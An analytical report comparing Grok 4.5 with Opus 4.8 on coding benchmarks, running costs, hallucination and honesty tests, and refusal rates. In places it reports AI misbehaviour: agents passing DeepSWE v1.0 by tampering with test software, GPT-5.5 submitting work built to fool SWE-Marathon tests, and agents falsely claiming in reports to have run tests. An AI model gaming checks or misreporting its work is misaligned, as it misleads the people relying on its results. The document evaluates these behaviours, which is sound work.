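Grok 4.5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.2 points on DeepSWE v1.0 but trailed it by 6.0 on v1.1. The 12-point swing is surprising because the version numbers suggest only a small update to the test.

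The 113 tasks stayed the same. Datacurve, which created DeepSWE, wrote them for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The projects never adopted the solutions, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The tests check how the changed program behaves and accept any solution that works. According to Epoch AI, each model on the public leaderboard attempts the full set four times at each effort setting, without internet access.

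*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve's note on the revision, describes three main changes:

- The agent must commit its work with Git. The grading software then copies only the committed changes into a fresh container and tests them there. An agent can no longer pass by tampering with the test software in its own container.
- The agent starts from a more natural Git set-up, with all later history removed.
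- Datacurve fixed outdated dependencies, which are the outside software a project needs, and removed tests that gave inconsistent results.

The harness changed as well. For the v1.0 scores in the model card, Artificial Analysis ran Grok in Grok Build and Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code. For v1.1, Datacurve ran both in mini-swe-agent, a small open-source harness that works with any model. Datacurve had also tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on v1.0 in mini-swe-agent, which helps to separate the two changes:

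| Model | v1.0, developer's harness | v1.0, mini-swe-agent | v1.1, mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | No score in either source | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 70% | 67% |

Opus gained about two points from the change of harness and one from the change of version. Grok lost nine points in total, but there is no middle score to show how much of the loss came from each change. Datacurve published its comparison in June, before Grok 4.5 came out.

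The ten combinations of model and effort setting in that comparison give a rough idea of how v1.1 affects scores. Their changes ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 9.1, with an average gain of 0.9. If v1.1 lowered Grok's score by 3.8 points, as much as the worst of the ten, the change of harness and tester would still account for the other 5.2. If v1.1 raised Grok's score, that change would account for more than nine. The harness is therefore probably the main reason for Grok's fall.

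That conclusion could still be wrong. The new version may have affected Grok differently from the ten others, for example if Grok left finished work uncommitted, which would presumably count as a failure in v1.1. Grok could also have benefited on v1.0 from a shortcut that the new grading blocks, although neither SpaceXAI nor Datacurve reports any sign of this. Datacurve searched the projects' later history for solutions that agents on v1.0 could have used, and found none.

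Artificial Analysis and Datacurve may also have used different time limits or other settings, which would help explain why the table shows lower scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their own developers' harnesses than in mini-swe-agent. One would expect the opposite, since a developer can train a model for its own harness. If Opus had scored 58% in the Artificial Analysis run too, Grok's lead would have been four points instead of six.

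The v1.0 result is more useful for choosing between Grok Build and Claude Code because it tests the products as customers use them. v1.1 is the better guide for a company that wants to put one of the models into its own agent. Together, the results do not show which model is better in general. Running Grok 4.5 on v1.1 in Grok Build would show how much of the difference comes from the harness. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a guide to running the benchmark, its software can already run Claude Code and Codex directly. The guide does not list Grok Build.

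### The lead on SWE-Marathon

SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.5 is "exceptionally capable" in long engineering tasks and that it beat every other leading model the company tested on SWE-Marathon. Grok scored 29%, Opus 4.8 26% and Fable 5 24%.

The benchmark has 20 very large tasks, such as writing a compiler for the C programming language and building a workplace chat service similar to Slack. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for a task, while the agent gets two to ten hours. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, most of which are earlier text that the harness resends to the model with each request.

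Scoring is all or nothing. Opus 4.7 once wrote and submitted a C compiler that passed 778 of the 780 tests it could see, and received no credit. A score of 29% therefore does not measure how close a model came in the other 71% of attempts.

Long tasks also give agents time to look for ways to cheat. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 submitted work designed to fool the tests in 26% of its attempts, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. The grading software caught every case they identified, so none of them raised a score. The study did not include Grok.

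Desai and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness five times on each task, for 100 attempts each. SpaceXAI does not state how many times it ran Grok, but all six scores in its comparison are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 attempts. If Grok also had 100 attempts, it succeeded in three more than Opus.

The standard error of a score measures how much it typically varies by chance:

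SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded and n is the number of attempts. For the two models this gives

Grok 4.5: √(0.29 × 0.71 / 100) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

Opus 4.8: √(0.26 × 0.74 / 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

The standard error of the difference combines the two:

√(0.045² + 0.044²) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

Grok's 3-point lead is less than half the standard error of the difference. If the models were equally good, one would still lead the other by at least 3 points in more than 60% of such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from Opus being about 9 points better to Grok being about 15 points better.

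Distinguishing a 3-point gap from chance would require a standard error of about 1.5 points, which would take nearly 1,800 attempts per model. That would be expensive, since Desai and colleagues put the cost of a full set of runs at tens of thousands of dollars. They also warn that one or two runs per task are too few to detect small differences.

The calculation also treats all 100 attempts as independent, although they are repeated attempts at only 20 tasks. If a model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the repetitions would add no information, and Grok's score would have a standard error of about 10 points (√(0.29 × 0.71 / 20)) as a measure of its performance on large software projects in general. Fable 5 ranks below Opus 4.8 here but beats it on most of the card's other coding tests, which is another reason to give the order little weight.

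Two of Grok's other leads also come from fairly small tests. FrontierSWE has 17 tasks, according to the benchmark comparison by Desai and colleagues. Agents get up to 20 hours per task and can earn partial credit. The score in the card, called dominance, measures how often a model beats a random baseline across the tasks. Grok's 5-point lead over Opus could easily depend on a single task.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs such as system administration and data processing. It has 89 tasks in the same comparison. If version 2.1 is the same size, Grok's 4.4-point lead is about four tasks. Artificial Analysis lists a slightly lower score for Grok, 81.6%, which would reduce the lead to two or three tasks.

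### Results from outside testers

Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.5 for its release and gave it 54 on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. That was 16 points more than Grok 4.3 and put it fourth, behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists scores of 60 for Fable 5, 56 for Opus 4.8 and 54 for Grok 4.5 on 17 July. By then three newer models, two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, also scored higher than Grok. The index is the broadest independent comparison of Grok and Opus from that month, and Grok's two-point deficit to Opus 4.8 fits "close to" very well. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests in the index, so these scores can't be compared with current ones.

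Grok did better on the firm's Coding Agent Index, which combines DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA (which tests how well a model answers questions about existing code). Grok scored 76 in Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code.

The release-day article gives no score for Opus 4.8, but one can be estimated from the model card. Averaging each model's three scores in the card gives 76.4 for Grok ((62.0 + 83.3 + 84.0) / 3) and about 72 for Opus 4.8 ((55.8 + 78.9 + 82.0) / 3). The same method comes within a point of the published scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Grok's four-point lead is not additional evidence, however, because it mostly repeats results already in the card, including the version of DeepSWE on which Grok did well.

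Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, separately tested Grok 4.5 on its software test, APEX-SWE. Half of the test consists of integration tasks, in which the model builds and connects systems, and the other half consists of observability tasks, in which it finds the cause of a fault from records of how a system behaved. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that Grok 4.5 scored 51.2% overall, second only to Fable 5.

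SpaceXAI's card gives Opus 4.8 a score of 47.3% on this test, which seems to be a mistake. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reports 47.3% for the integration half alone and 45.3% overall:

| Model | Integration | Observability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 65.0% | 37.3% | 51.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.3% | 43.3% | 45.3% |

If SpaceXAI copied the wrong figure, it understated its own lead, which was 5.9 points instead of 3.9. Grok was much better at building and connecting systems, and Opus was better at diagnosing faults. Mercor gives a margin of error of 6.0 points for Grok's overall score, so the lead is uncertain. Mercor also tested Opus at high effort, not max, and on DeepSWE v1.1 Opus scored seven points higher at max than at high.

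Opus 4.8 scored 42.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, while Grok scored 34.2%. The gap was wider in investment banking, at 50.6% to 37.3%. Grok often did much of a task without completing it. In corporate law, it fully solved 25.4% of the tasks, but its average score with partial credit was 52.2%.

Benchmarks leave out much of what matters to a programmer, such as how often a model needs correcting. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, the software engineer Osmani described Musk's "Opus-class" label as "directionally fair". The remark carries some weight because Osmani had been sceptical of earlier Grok launches, but it is one person's impression from the week of the release.

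### Judging the June claim

The next table compares Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.8 on the tests discussed so far and four others from the model card. "Level" means chance or a difference in set-up could easily explain the gap.

| Test | Grok's lead or deficit | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.0 | +6.2 points | Ahead, in its own harness |
| τ³-Banking | +5.0 points | Ahead |
| APEX-SWE | +5.9 points | Probably ahead |
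| FrontierSWE | +5 points | Level, perhaps ahead |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +4.4 points | Level, perhaps ahead |
| SWE-Marathon | +3.0 points | Level |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | +2.0 points | Level |
| ProgramBench | +0.1 points | Level |
| CAD-Bench | −0.1 points | Level |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −4.5 points | Behind |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | −6.0 points | Behind, in a common harness |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −6.4 points | Behind |
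| APEX-Agents | −8.3 points | Behind |
| GDPval-AA v2 | −65 rating points | Behind |

In τ³-Banking, the model uses a bank's software to serve customers and must follow the bank's rules. Grok completed 32.6% of the tasks, the second-highest score in the card. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without the source code. CAD-Bench tests how well a model designs three-dimensional parts.

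The tests overlap, and SpaceXAI chose most of them, so counting wins is not a good way to judge which model is better. Cursor left out its own CursorBench because of the contaminated training data.

The model card probably contains at least one other error. SpaceXAI gives scores of 38.4% for Grok and 40.7% for Opus on both RelBench, which tests predictions from databases, and DeepSearchQA, which tests web research. Someone probably copied one pair of scores into the wrong place, though the match could be a coincidence.

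Grok was run in SpaceXAI's own harness on at least four tests in the table (DeepSWE v1.0, Terminal-Bench, FrontierSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA), and it beat Opus 4.8 on all four. Its results on the other tests were mixed. This pattern fits the DeepSWE reversal and suggests that "perhaps exceeding" described Grok Build as a product more accurately than the model inside it. Opus led more consistently in office and professional work, except on the banking test.

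If Musk meant Opus 4.7, his claim understated the model SpaceXAI released. Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.7 by 21.9 points on DeepSWE v1.0, 13 on SWE-Marathon and 4.4 on Terminal-Bench. The two were nearly equal on SWE-Bench Pro, where Grok scored 64.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, and on APEX-Agents, where Grok scored 34.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 33.9%. The last figure is calculated from Mercor's report that Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor by 8.6 points.

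Measured against Opus 4.8, Musk's description of Grok 4.5 as "close to" Opus was fair for programming and somewhat generous for professional work. Grok 4.5 did exceed Opus 4.8 on some programming tests, as his "perhaps exceeding" suggested, but mostly by margins that a different harness or another set of runs could reverse. The unfinished version he described in June may have been further behind.

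## What Grok 4.5 costs to run

When Grok 4.5 was released, Musk promoted its efficiency as much as its quality. In a post that Axios quotes, he called it "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost" than Opus. A model that solves a task with fewer tokens usually finishes sooner and costs less, even at the same price per token.

### How SpaceXAI bills a task

SpaceXAI charges for three kinds of token. New input is text that the model has to process for the first time, such as a request, a file or an error message. Cached input is text it has already processed in an earlier request. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning before the answer. The bill for a task is

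Cost = (P₁ × new input + P₂ × cached input + P₃ × output) / 1,000,000

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the prices per million tokens. At launch they were $2, $0.50 and $6.

Cached input has its own price because a harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the operator has stored the intermediate results for the earlier text, it doesn't need to recalculate them, and it passes on part of the saving.

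Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, works for 20 steps, and adds 4,000 tokens to the conversation at each step, including 700 written by the model. Over the session the model receives 1.16 million input tokens, but only 96,000 of them are new. At the launch prices the new input costs $0.19, the cached input $0.53 and the output $0.08, for a total of about $0.81. Without the cache discount, the same session would cost $2.40.

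### The price list and its changes

SpaceXAI has kept the $2 and $6 prices but cut the price of cached input to $0.30. SpaceXAI's *Models*, a price list from when Grok 4.5 was still the company's recommended model, already shows the lower price, so the cut came within five weeks of the launch. SpaceXAI's *Pricing*, last updated on 10 October, has the same figure. At that price, the 20-step session would cost about $0.60 instead of $0.81.

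| Grok 4.5, price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at launch | $2 | $0.50 | $6 |
| Standard, October 2026 | $2 | $0.30 | $6 |
| Requests of 200,000 input tokens or more, October 2026 | $4 | $0.60 | $12 |
| Cursor's fast variant, at launch | $4 | Not stated | $18 |
| Cursor's fast variant, after August | $4 | $1 | $12 |

Cursor sells the fast variant to people who want quicker replies from the same model. Its July price page still listed the $18 output price, but a later version, which also mentions Grok 4.6, lists $12. The later version lists cached input at $0.50 for standard speed, so the same work can cost more through Cursor than directly from SpaceXAI.

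The higher rates for long requests apply to every token in the request, including the first 200,000. A request with 199,000 tokens of new input costs about $0.40 to read, and one with 201,000 costs about $0.80. Osmani warned that agents working on large codebases often trigger these rates. A harness can avoid them by summarising earlier work before the conversation gets that long, but the summary may leave out a detail the model needs later.

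Some fees don't depend on token counts. SpaceXAI charges $5 per thousand web searches or code executions on its servers, and up to $0.05 for a request that its filters reject before the model answers. Customers who want priority in the queue pay double for all tokens.

Grok 4.5 was cheap compared with the most capable models of July. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI’s newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) lists input and output prices of $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, $10 and $50 for Fable 5, and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's largest new model. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of that family, cost $1 and $6, so Grok 4.5 was not the cheapest model from a major American developer, even at launch.

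The gap then narrowed. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported on 30 July that Luna's price would fall to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra would fall to $2 and $12, the same as Grok's input price and twice its output price. OpenAI did not change Sol's price.

### Separating price from length

Take a single request with 100,000 tokens of new input and none from the cache. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 wrote about 14,000 output tokens per task on its Intelligence Index, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8, which puts Opus at 35,000 or more. At the July prices, the bills would be:

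| Output tokens | At Grok 4.5's prices | At Opus 4.8's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | $0.20 + $0.08 = $0.28 | $0.50 + $0.35 = $0.85 |
| 35,000 | $0.20 + $0.21 = $0.41 | $0.50 + $0.88 = $1.38 |

Grok's bill is at the top left, and Opus's, almost five times as high, is at the bottom right. Moving Opus to Grok's prices alone would save $0.97, while shortening its answers alone would save only $0.53. The two savings add up to more than the $1.09 difference between the bills because both include the price reduction on the tokens that shorter answers would remove.

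One fair way to divide the difference is to calculate it in both orders, price first and length first, and average the results. Price then accounts for about $0.77, or 70%, and shorter answers for about $0.33. The split depends heavily on the task, and answer length would matter more with less input and more output.

### What testers paid

Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 cost an average of $0.31 per task across the whole Intelligence Index, about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at its highest effort setting. Grok 4.5 also cost less per task than GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models with openly available parameters.

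For programming, the same article gives two figures for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, $2.59 per task in one place and $2.49 in another, without explaining the difference. It is only 4% and doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5.5 at $5.07 and Fable 5 at $11.80. Artificial Analysis credits Grok's low cost partly to its prices and partly to its low token use. Dividing each cost by the number of tokens gives a better idea of how the two combine:

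| Model and harness | Tokens per coding task | Cost per task | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 1.9 million | $2.49 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.2 million | $5.07 | $0.82 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 7.2 million | $11.80 | $1.64 |

Grok used 69% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 but cost only 51% less, so its average token cost more, even though GPT-5.5 has much higher list prices. GPT-5.5 must have read most of its input from the cache, where tokens are cheap, so many of the extra tokens it used were presumably cheap. A larger share of Grok's tokens were probably new input or output, so its low prices still helped.

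Artificial Analysis calculates these costs from pay-per-token prices, including cache discounts and any charge for storing text in the cache. Many people instead use coding agents through a subscription, according to *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, the Spanish version of the firm's results page. Their cost per task depends on the plan and how much of the allowance they use. The July figures can't be compared with newer ones because the firm has since replaced DeepSWE and moved to a later version of Terminal-Bench, as *Coding Agent Benchmarks* shows.

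A model with lower list prices can still cost more to run. In October, *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested agents using the next generation of models on questions about an archive of scanned financial records. Grok 4.7 cost $3.55 per attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.56, although Opus 5.5 had twice the price for new input and more than three times the price for output.

Caching explains most of the result. Grok 4.7 read about 970,000 tokens per attempt at the full price of $2 per million, which alone cost $1.94. Opus 5.5 read only 3,000 tokens at full price. Anthropic charged $5 per million to store about 150,000 tokens in the cache, then $0.20 per million each time the model reread them, compared with $0.50 for Grok 4.7. The comparison did not include Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI bills it by the same method, so a harness that uses the cache poorly would raise its costs too.

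### Speed and token use

SpaceXAI advertises 80 output tokens per second for Grok 4.5. *Model Drop*, a handyai newsletter article from the day after the release, cites an independent measurement of roughly 90. Users also wait while the model reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis measured 5.33 seconds until the first token of the answer, compared with a median of 12.93 seconds for models in a similar price range.

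The number of tokens a model writes often affects the waiting time more than its speed does. On SWE-Bench Pro, SpaceXAI reports an average of 15,954 output tokens per task for Grok 4.5 and 67,020 for Opus 4.8, 4.2 times as many. At 80 tokens per second, writing them would take Grok about 3 minutes and 20 seconds and Opus about 14 minutes. These times exclude running tests and other commands. The output tokens alone would cost about $0.10 per task for Grok and $1.68 for Opus.

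Opus 4.8 ran at max effort, presumably its wordiest setting, so a customer could get shorter and cheaper output from it at a lower setting, with some loss of accuracy. Grok ran at high, the top of the three settings that Cursor offers.

The company also says that Grok 4.5 solves tasks in under half as many steps as comparable leading models, but it doesn't name the models or the tasks. If true, this would save more than half the cost of a long session, because the harness resends everything before it with each extra step. In the 20-step example, stopping after 10 steps would cut the bill at launch prices by 61%, from $0.81 to $0.32.

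An outside test with longer tasks showed no such advantage. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a robot's navigation software, each with a limit of about 90 minutes. Grok 4.5 used 8.91 million tokens per task, about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.32 million. Grok needed 197 steps and 74.9 minutes on average, close to Sol's 214 steps and 71.3 minutes.

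All but one of the models ran in the same outside harness, so Grok may have used more tokens there than it would in Grok Build. It also solved more tasks than any other model, and some of the extra tokens may have gone into finishing work that others abandoned. But the claim that Grok 4.5 is "more token-efficient" clearly doesn't hold for every kind of task.

Li and colleagues estimated the cost at $10.95 per task for Grok and $21.14 for Sol. Grok's figure looks too low because it works out at $1.23 per million tokens, which is possible only with a cache discount or a price below $2 for new input. Sol's works out at $4.89, almost its full input price of $5, so the two estimates may have been calculated differently. Without any discount, Grok's tasks would have cost at least $17.80 each, and most of its cost advantage per attempt would disappear.

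### The cost of a successful task

Customers also pay for failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore defines the cost of a correct solution as

Cost per success = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each success costs twice as much as an attempt. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

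Grok looks better by the formula on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. It solved 28.3% of the tasks at about $39 per solved task, while Sol solved 15.2% at about $139. Even at $17.80 per attempt, Grok would cost $63 per solved task.

These figures describe a single run through the whole test. They don't predict what a customer would pay to keep retrying one task, because the formula assumes each attempt has the same, independent chance of success.

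The customer must also be able to recognise a failure. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims, and found that many failed attempts ended without an error after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A person or a reliable automatic check has to find these mistakes. If each check costs H, the formula becomes

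Cost per success = (C + H) / R

In the earlier example, the bills were $0.28 for Grok 4.5 and $1.38 for Opus 4.8. If the models succeed as often as they did on SWE-Bench Pro, 64.7% of the time for Grok and 69.2% for Opus, each success costs $0.44 with Grok and $1.99 with Opus, before the cost of checking. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $15.90 with Grok and $16.44 with Opus. Opus is cheaper per success if each check costs more than about $15.40.

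The example combines token counts from one test with success rates from another, so its exact break-even point is not reliable. But for work that people must review carefully, a success rate a few percentage points higher can be worth more than a large discount on tokens. Grok's low price matters most where software can check the result, as with many programming tasks.

### SpaceXAI's own costs

SpaceXAI has not published what it spends to run Grok 4.5. That cost can't be worked out from the list price, because the company could be making a profit or a loss on it.

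The cost of each token depends heavily on how many conversations each processor handles at once. As an invented example that ignores the work of reading input, suppose a rack of 72 GPUs costs $288 an hour, or $0.08 a second. If it serves 1,000 conversations at 80 tokens per second each, it produces 80,000 tokens a second at a cost of $1 per million. With only 100 conversations at the same speed, the cost rises to $10 per million, well above the $6 that customers pay. The same model at the same price can therefore be profitable at busy times and lose money at quiet ones. This may also be why developers charge extra for fast service, since serving fewer conversations at once is one way to make each of them faster.

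SpaceXAI's prices reflect more than the cost of computing. Grok 4.6 is about the same size as Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI charges $0.50 for its cached input, compared with $0.30 for Grok 4.5's. At launch, SpaceXAI made Grok 4.5 free for a limited time in Grok Build and Cursor. Cursor also doubled the usage included in its subscriptions for the first week, later extending the offer to 21 July. Such offers win customers and may produce training data, so a company might accept a loss on them.

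When demand is high, every GPU that serves Grok is one SpaceXAI can't lease to Anthropic or Google. That lost rent is part of the cost of offering Grok at $2 and $6, along with the price of Cursor's data and the cost of training V9, and none of these costs can be worked out from the price list.

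## Honesty, factual accuracy and safety tests

On release day Musk described Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, Axios reported, but customers had no safety results to judge it by. The next day handyai noted that Grok 4.5 had no model card, although xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, six days after the release.

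Customers can use a model card, or system card, to learn what a model does badly and how its developer tested it for misuse. If the card comes out with the model, it is also evidence that the developer ran the tests before release. SpaceXAI gives no dates for its safety tests, so its late card doesn't show that it ran them before release. The delay mattered less to people who use Grok on its website, in its apps or on X, because they got the model eight days after the card.

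The closest thing to an earlier safety statement is xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), a general policy that took effect on 30 June and does not mention Grok 4.5. It makes safety evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". xAI says it will document the results but doesn't promise to publish them, so it could follow the policy and still issue a card late.

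The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that SpaceXAI may have broken California's transparency act by publishing no report alongside Grok 4.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Outsiders can't tell whether the act covers Grok 4.5, because SpaceXAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model.

The company had been slower to publish a model card a year earlier. On 17 July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without one, and that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. The card followed in August. xAI also published a safety policy that month and, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, broke it almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

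### Two hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. SpaceXAI reports a hallucination rate of 0.98% for Grok 4.5, while Artificial Analysis measured 54%. Both rates can be right because they have different denominators and come from very different questions.

Artificial Analysis uses its own test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, written so that only an expert would know the answer. The model can't search for information. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right:

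Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Accuracy, by contrast, is the number of correct answers divided by all the questions. Applied to 100 questions, the published rates give these results:

| Out of 100 questions | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 52 |
| Incorrect | 16 | 26 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 49 | 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 16 of 65 (25%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |
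| Incorrect share of definite answers | 16 of 51 (31%) | 26 of 78 (33%) |

The last row counts only correct and incorrect answers, so it matters most to someone who has just received an answer. By that measure, Grok 4.5 is wrong about as often as Grok 4.3, though it attempts many more questions.

Per 100 questions, Grok 4.5 gives 17 more correct answers than Grok 4.3 and 10 more incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones to get a net score, which rose from 18 to 26. But Grok 4.3 is the better model for questions like these if a wrong answer does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as may well be the case for a lawyer looking for a precedent.

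Grok 4.3 was also unusually cautious. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5, both with 39% accuracy. Grok 4.5 hallucinates less and is more accurate than either model. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped the questions that had become too easy, so these scores aren't comparable with current ones. The lowest hallucination rate on the new version is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

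SpaceXAI says its own figure measures how often a model makes an unsupported or fabricated claim in a single response to someone looking for information. The denominator therefore seems to be all responses, including the correct ones, which would mean that about one response in 100 contains a hallucination. If the company instead counted individual statements, and each response contained ten, 100 responses would contain about ten hallucinations.

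The same behaviour can produce both rates. Suppose a model receives 100 fairly easy questions, answers 98 correctly, declines one and gets one wrong. SpaceXAI's method gives a hallucination rate of 1%, since one response in 100 was false. The formula used by Artificial Analysis gives 50%, since the model gave a false answer to one of the two questions it didn't answer correctly.

The denominator explains only part of the gap. Grok 4.5 gave false answers to about 26% of all questions in the independent test, still far more than 1%. Those questions were deliberately hard, and the model had to answer from memory. SpaceXAI places its own test under search and "grounded answering", so Grok may have been able to look things up, although the company doesn't confirm this.

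SpaceXAI's test is internal, and the company has not published the questions or how many there were. The company reports rates of 1.14% for GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Opus 4.8. Grok's lead over GPT-5.5 is so small that the company would need about 33,000 questions per model to distinguish it from chance.

### Tests of honesty

A model can be wrong without being dishonest, and it can mislead people about things it knows. SpaceXAI therefore reports four further tests of how Grok 4.5 behaves:

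| Test | What SpaceXAI measures | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseClaimBench | Agent's reports on its work that are entirely true | 84% | Internal |
| MASK-Rectified | Lies under pressure, leaving out obvious role-play | 0.67% | Public test with altered grading |
| Sycophancy | Average loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 0.01% | Internal |
| Epistemic bias | Slanted answers, or opinions where the model should be neutral | 20.4% | Internal |

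FalseClaimBench, the most useful of these tests for programmers, checks whether an agent reports that it fixed a bug or ran a command when it did not. SpaceXAI compares the agent's report with the final state of the files and programs it was working on. In the hotel example, a report that the billing tests passed would be false if the agent had never run them. Opus 4.8 scored 59%, and GLM-5.2 scored 38%.

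Grok's 84% is well ahead of Opus, but about one in six of its reports was still at least partly false. At that rate, the chance that ten separate reports are all true is 17% (0.84¹⁰). SpaceXAI may have chosen tasks that make false claims more likely, in which case Grok's reports on everyday work would be true more often. The company has not published the tasks, how many there are or the harness it used, so nobody else can check the lead over Opus.

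MASK, the public test behind the second figure, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers a predecessor of Grok 4.5, explains the method. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and record its answer. To find out what it believes, they then ask about the same fact without that pressure. The first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief. The rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies, so a model can also score well by being evasive.

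SpaceXAI changed the grading for Grok 4.5 so that an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is "obviously (model-aware) role-playing" and not stating a real belief. This makes sense for fiction, since a model that plays a villain in a story isn't deceiving anyone. But many ways of putting a model under pressure also involve giving it a role. For example, a hotel owner might tell the model to act as the guest relations manager and deny that the booking software ever overcharged anyone, even though the model has just read a report of the fault. If the grader treats the denial as role-play, it won't count as a lie, even though it misleads the guest who reads it.

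SpaceXAI doesn't explain how the grader identifies role-play and gives no score under the original rules, so the improvement over earlier models is impossible to judge. xAI reported dishonesty rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20, using a modified version of MASK whose changes it did not describe. If 1,000 questions produced 270 lies and the grader classed 263 of them as role-play under the new rules, the rate would fall from 27% to 0.7% even if the model hadn't changed.

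In the sycophancy test, the model answers each question twice, once normally and once with misleading information from the user. The score is the drop in average accuracy, so a result of 0.01% means the misleading information made almost no difference to overall accuracy. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If the misleading information made 30 answers wrong and 29 others happened to become right, the net loss would be one answer.

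In the earlier card, xAI avoided this problem by counting how often an answer changed, which was 4% of the time for Grok 4.20. xAI also tested matters of opinion by making two copies of each real conversation, such as one about UFO sightings, and giving the user opposite beliefs in the two copies. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs. SpaceXAI reports neither measure for Grok 4.5, so the model's very low score applies only to questions with a known right answer.

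Epistemic bias is the weakest result of the four. SpaceXAI compares the model's answers to opposite framings of the same contentious question and looks for answers that favour one side. It calls a rate of 20.4% "contained", although roughly one answer in five failed the test. The company doesn't say which topics it used, which side the model favoured or how other models did. Those details would be especially useful because the model's owner advertises it as truth-seeking and offers it on his own social network. SpaceXAI left the test out of the card for Grok 4.6.

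### Refusals and jailbreaks

To prevent misuse, SpaceXAI says it trains the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm, and adds standing instructions through the system prompt. Filters may also check users' requests for topics such as biological weapons. The next table shows how often Grok 4.5 gave help it should have refused. SpaceXAI reports the weapons results as refusal rates, which the table converts to the same measure.

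| Type of request | Share that Grok 4.5 wrongly answered |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in general, in six languages | 1.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.73% |
| Self-harm | 0.5% |
| Sexual abuse of children | 0.0% |
| Biological weapons | 2.1% |
| Chemical weapons | 3.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 2.1% |

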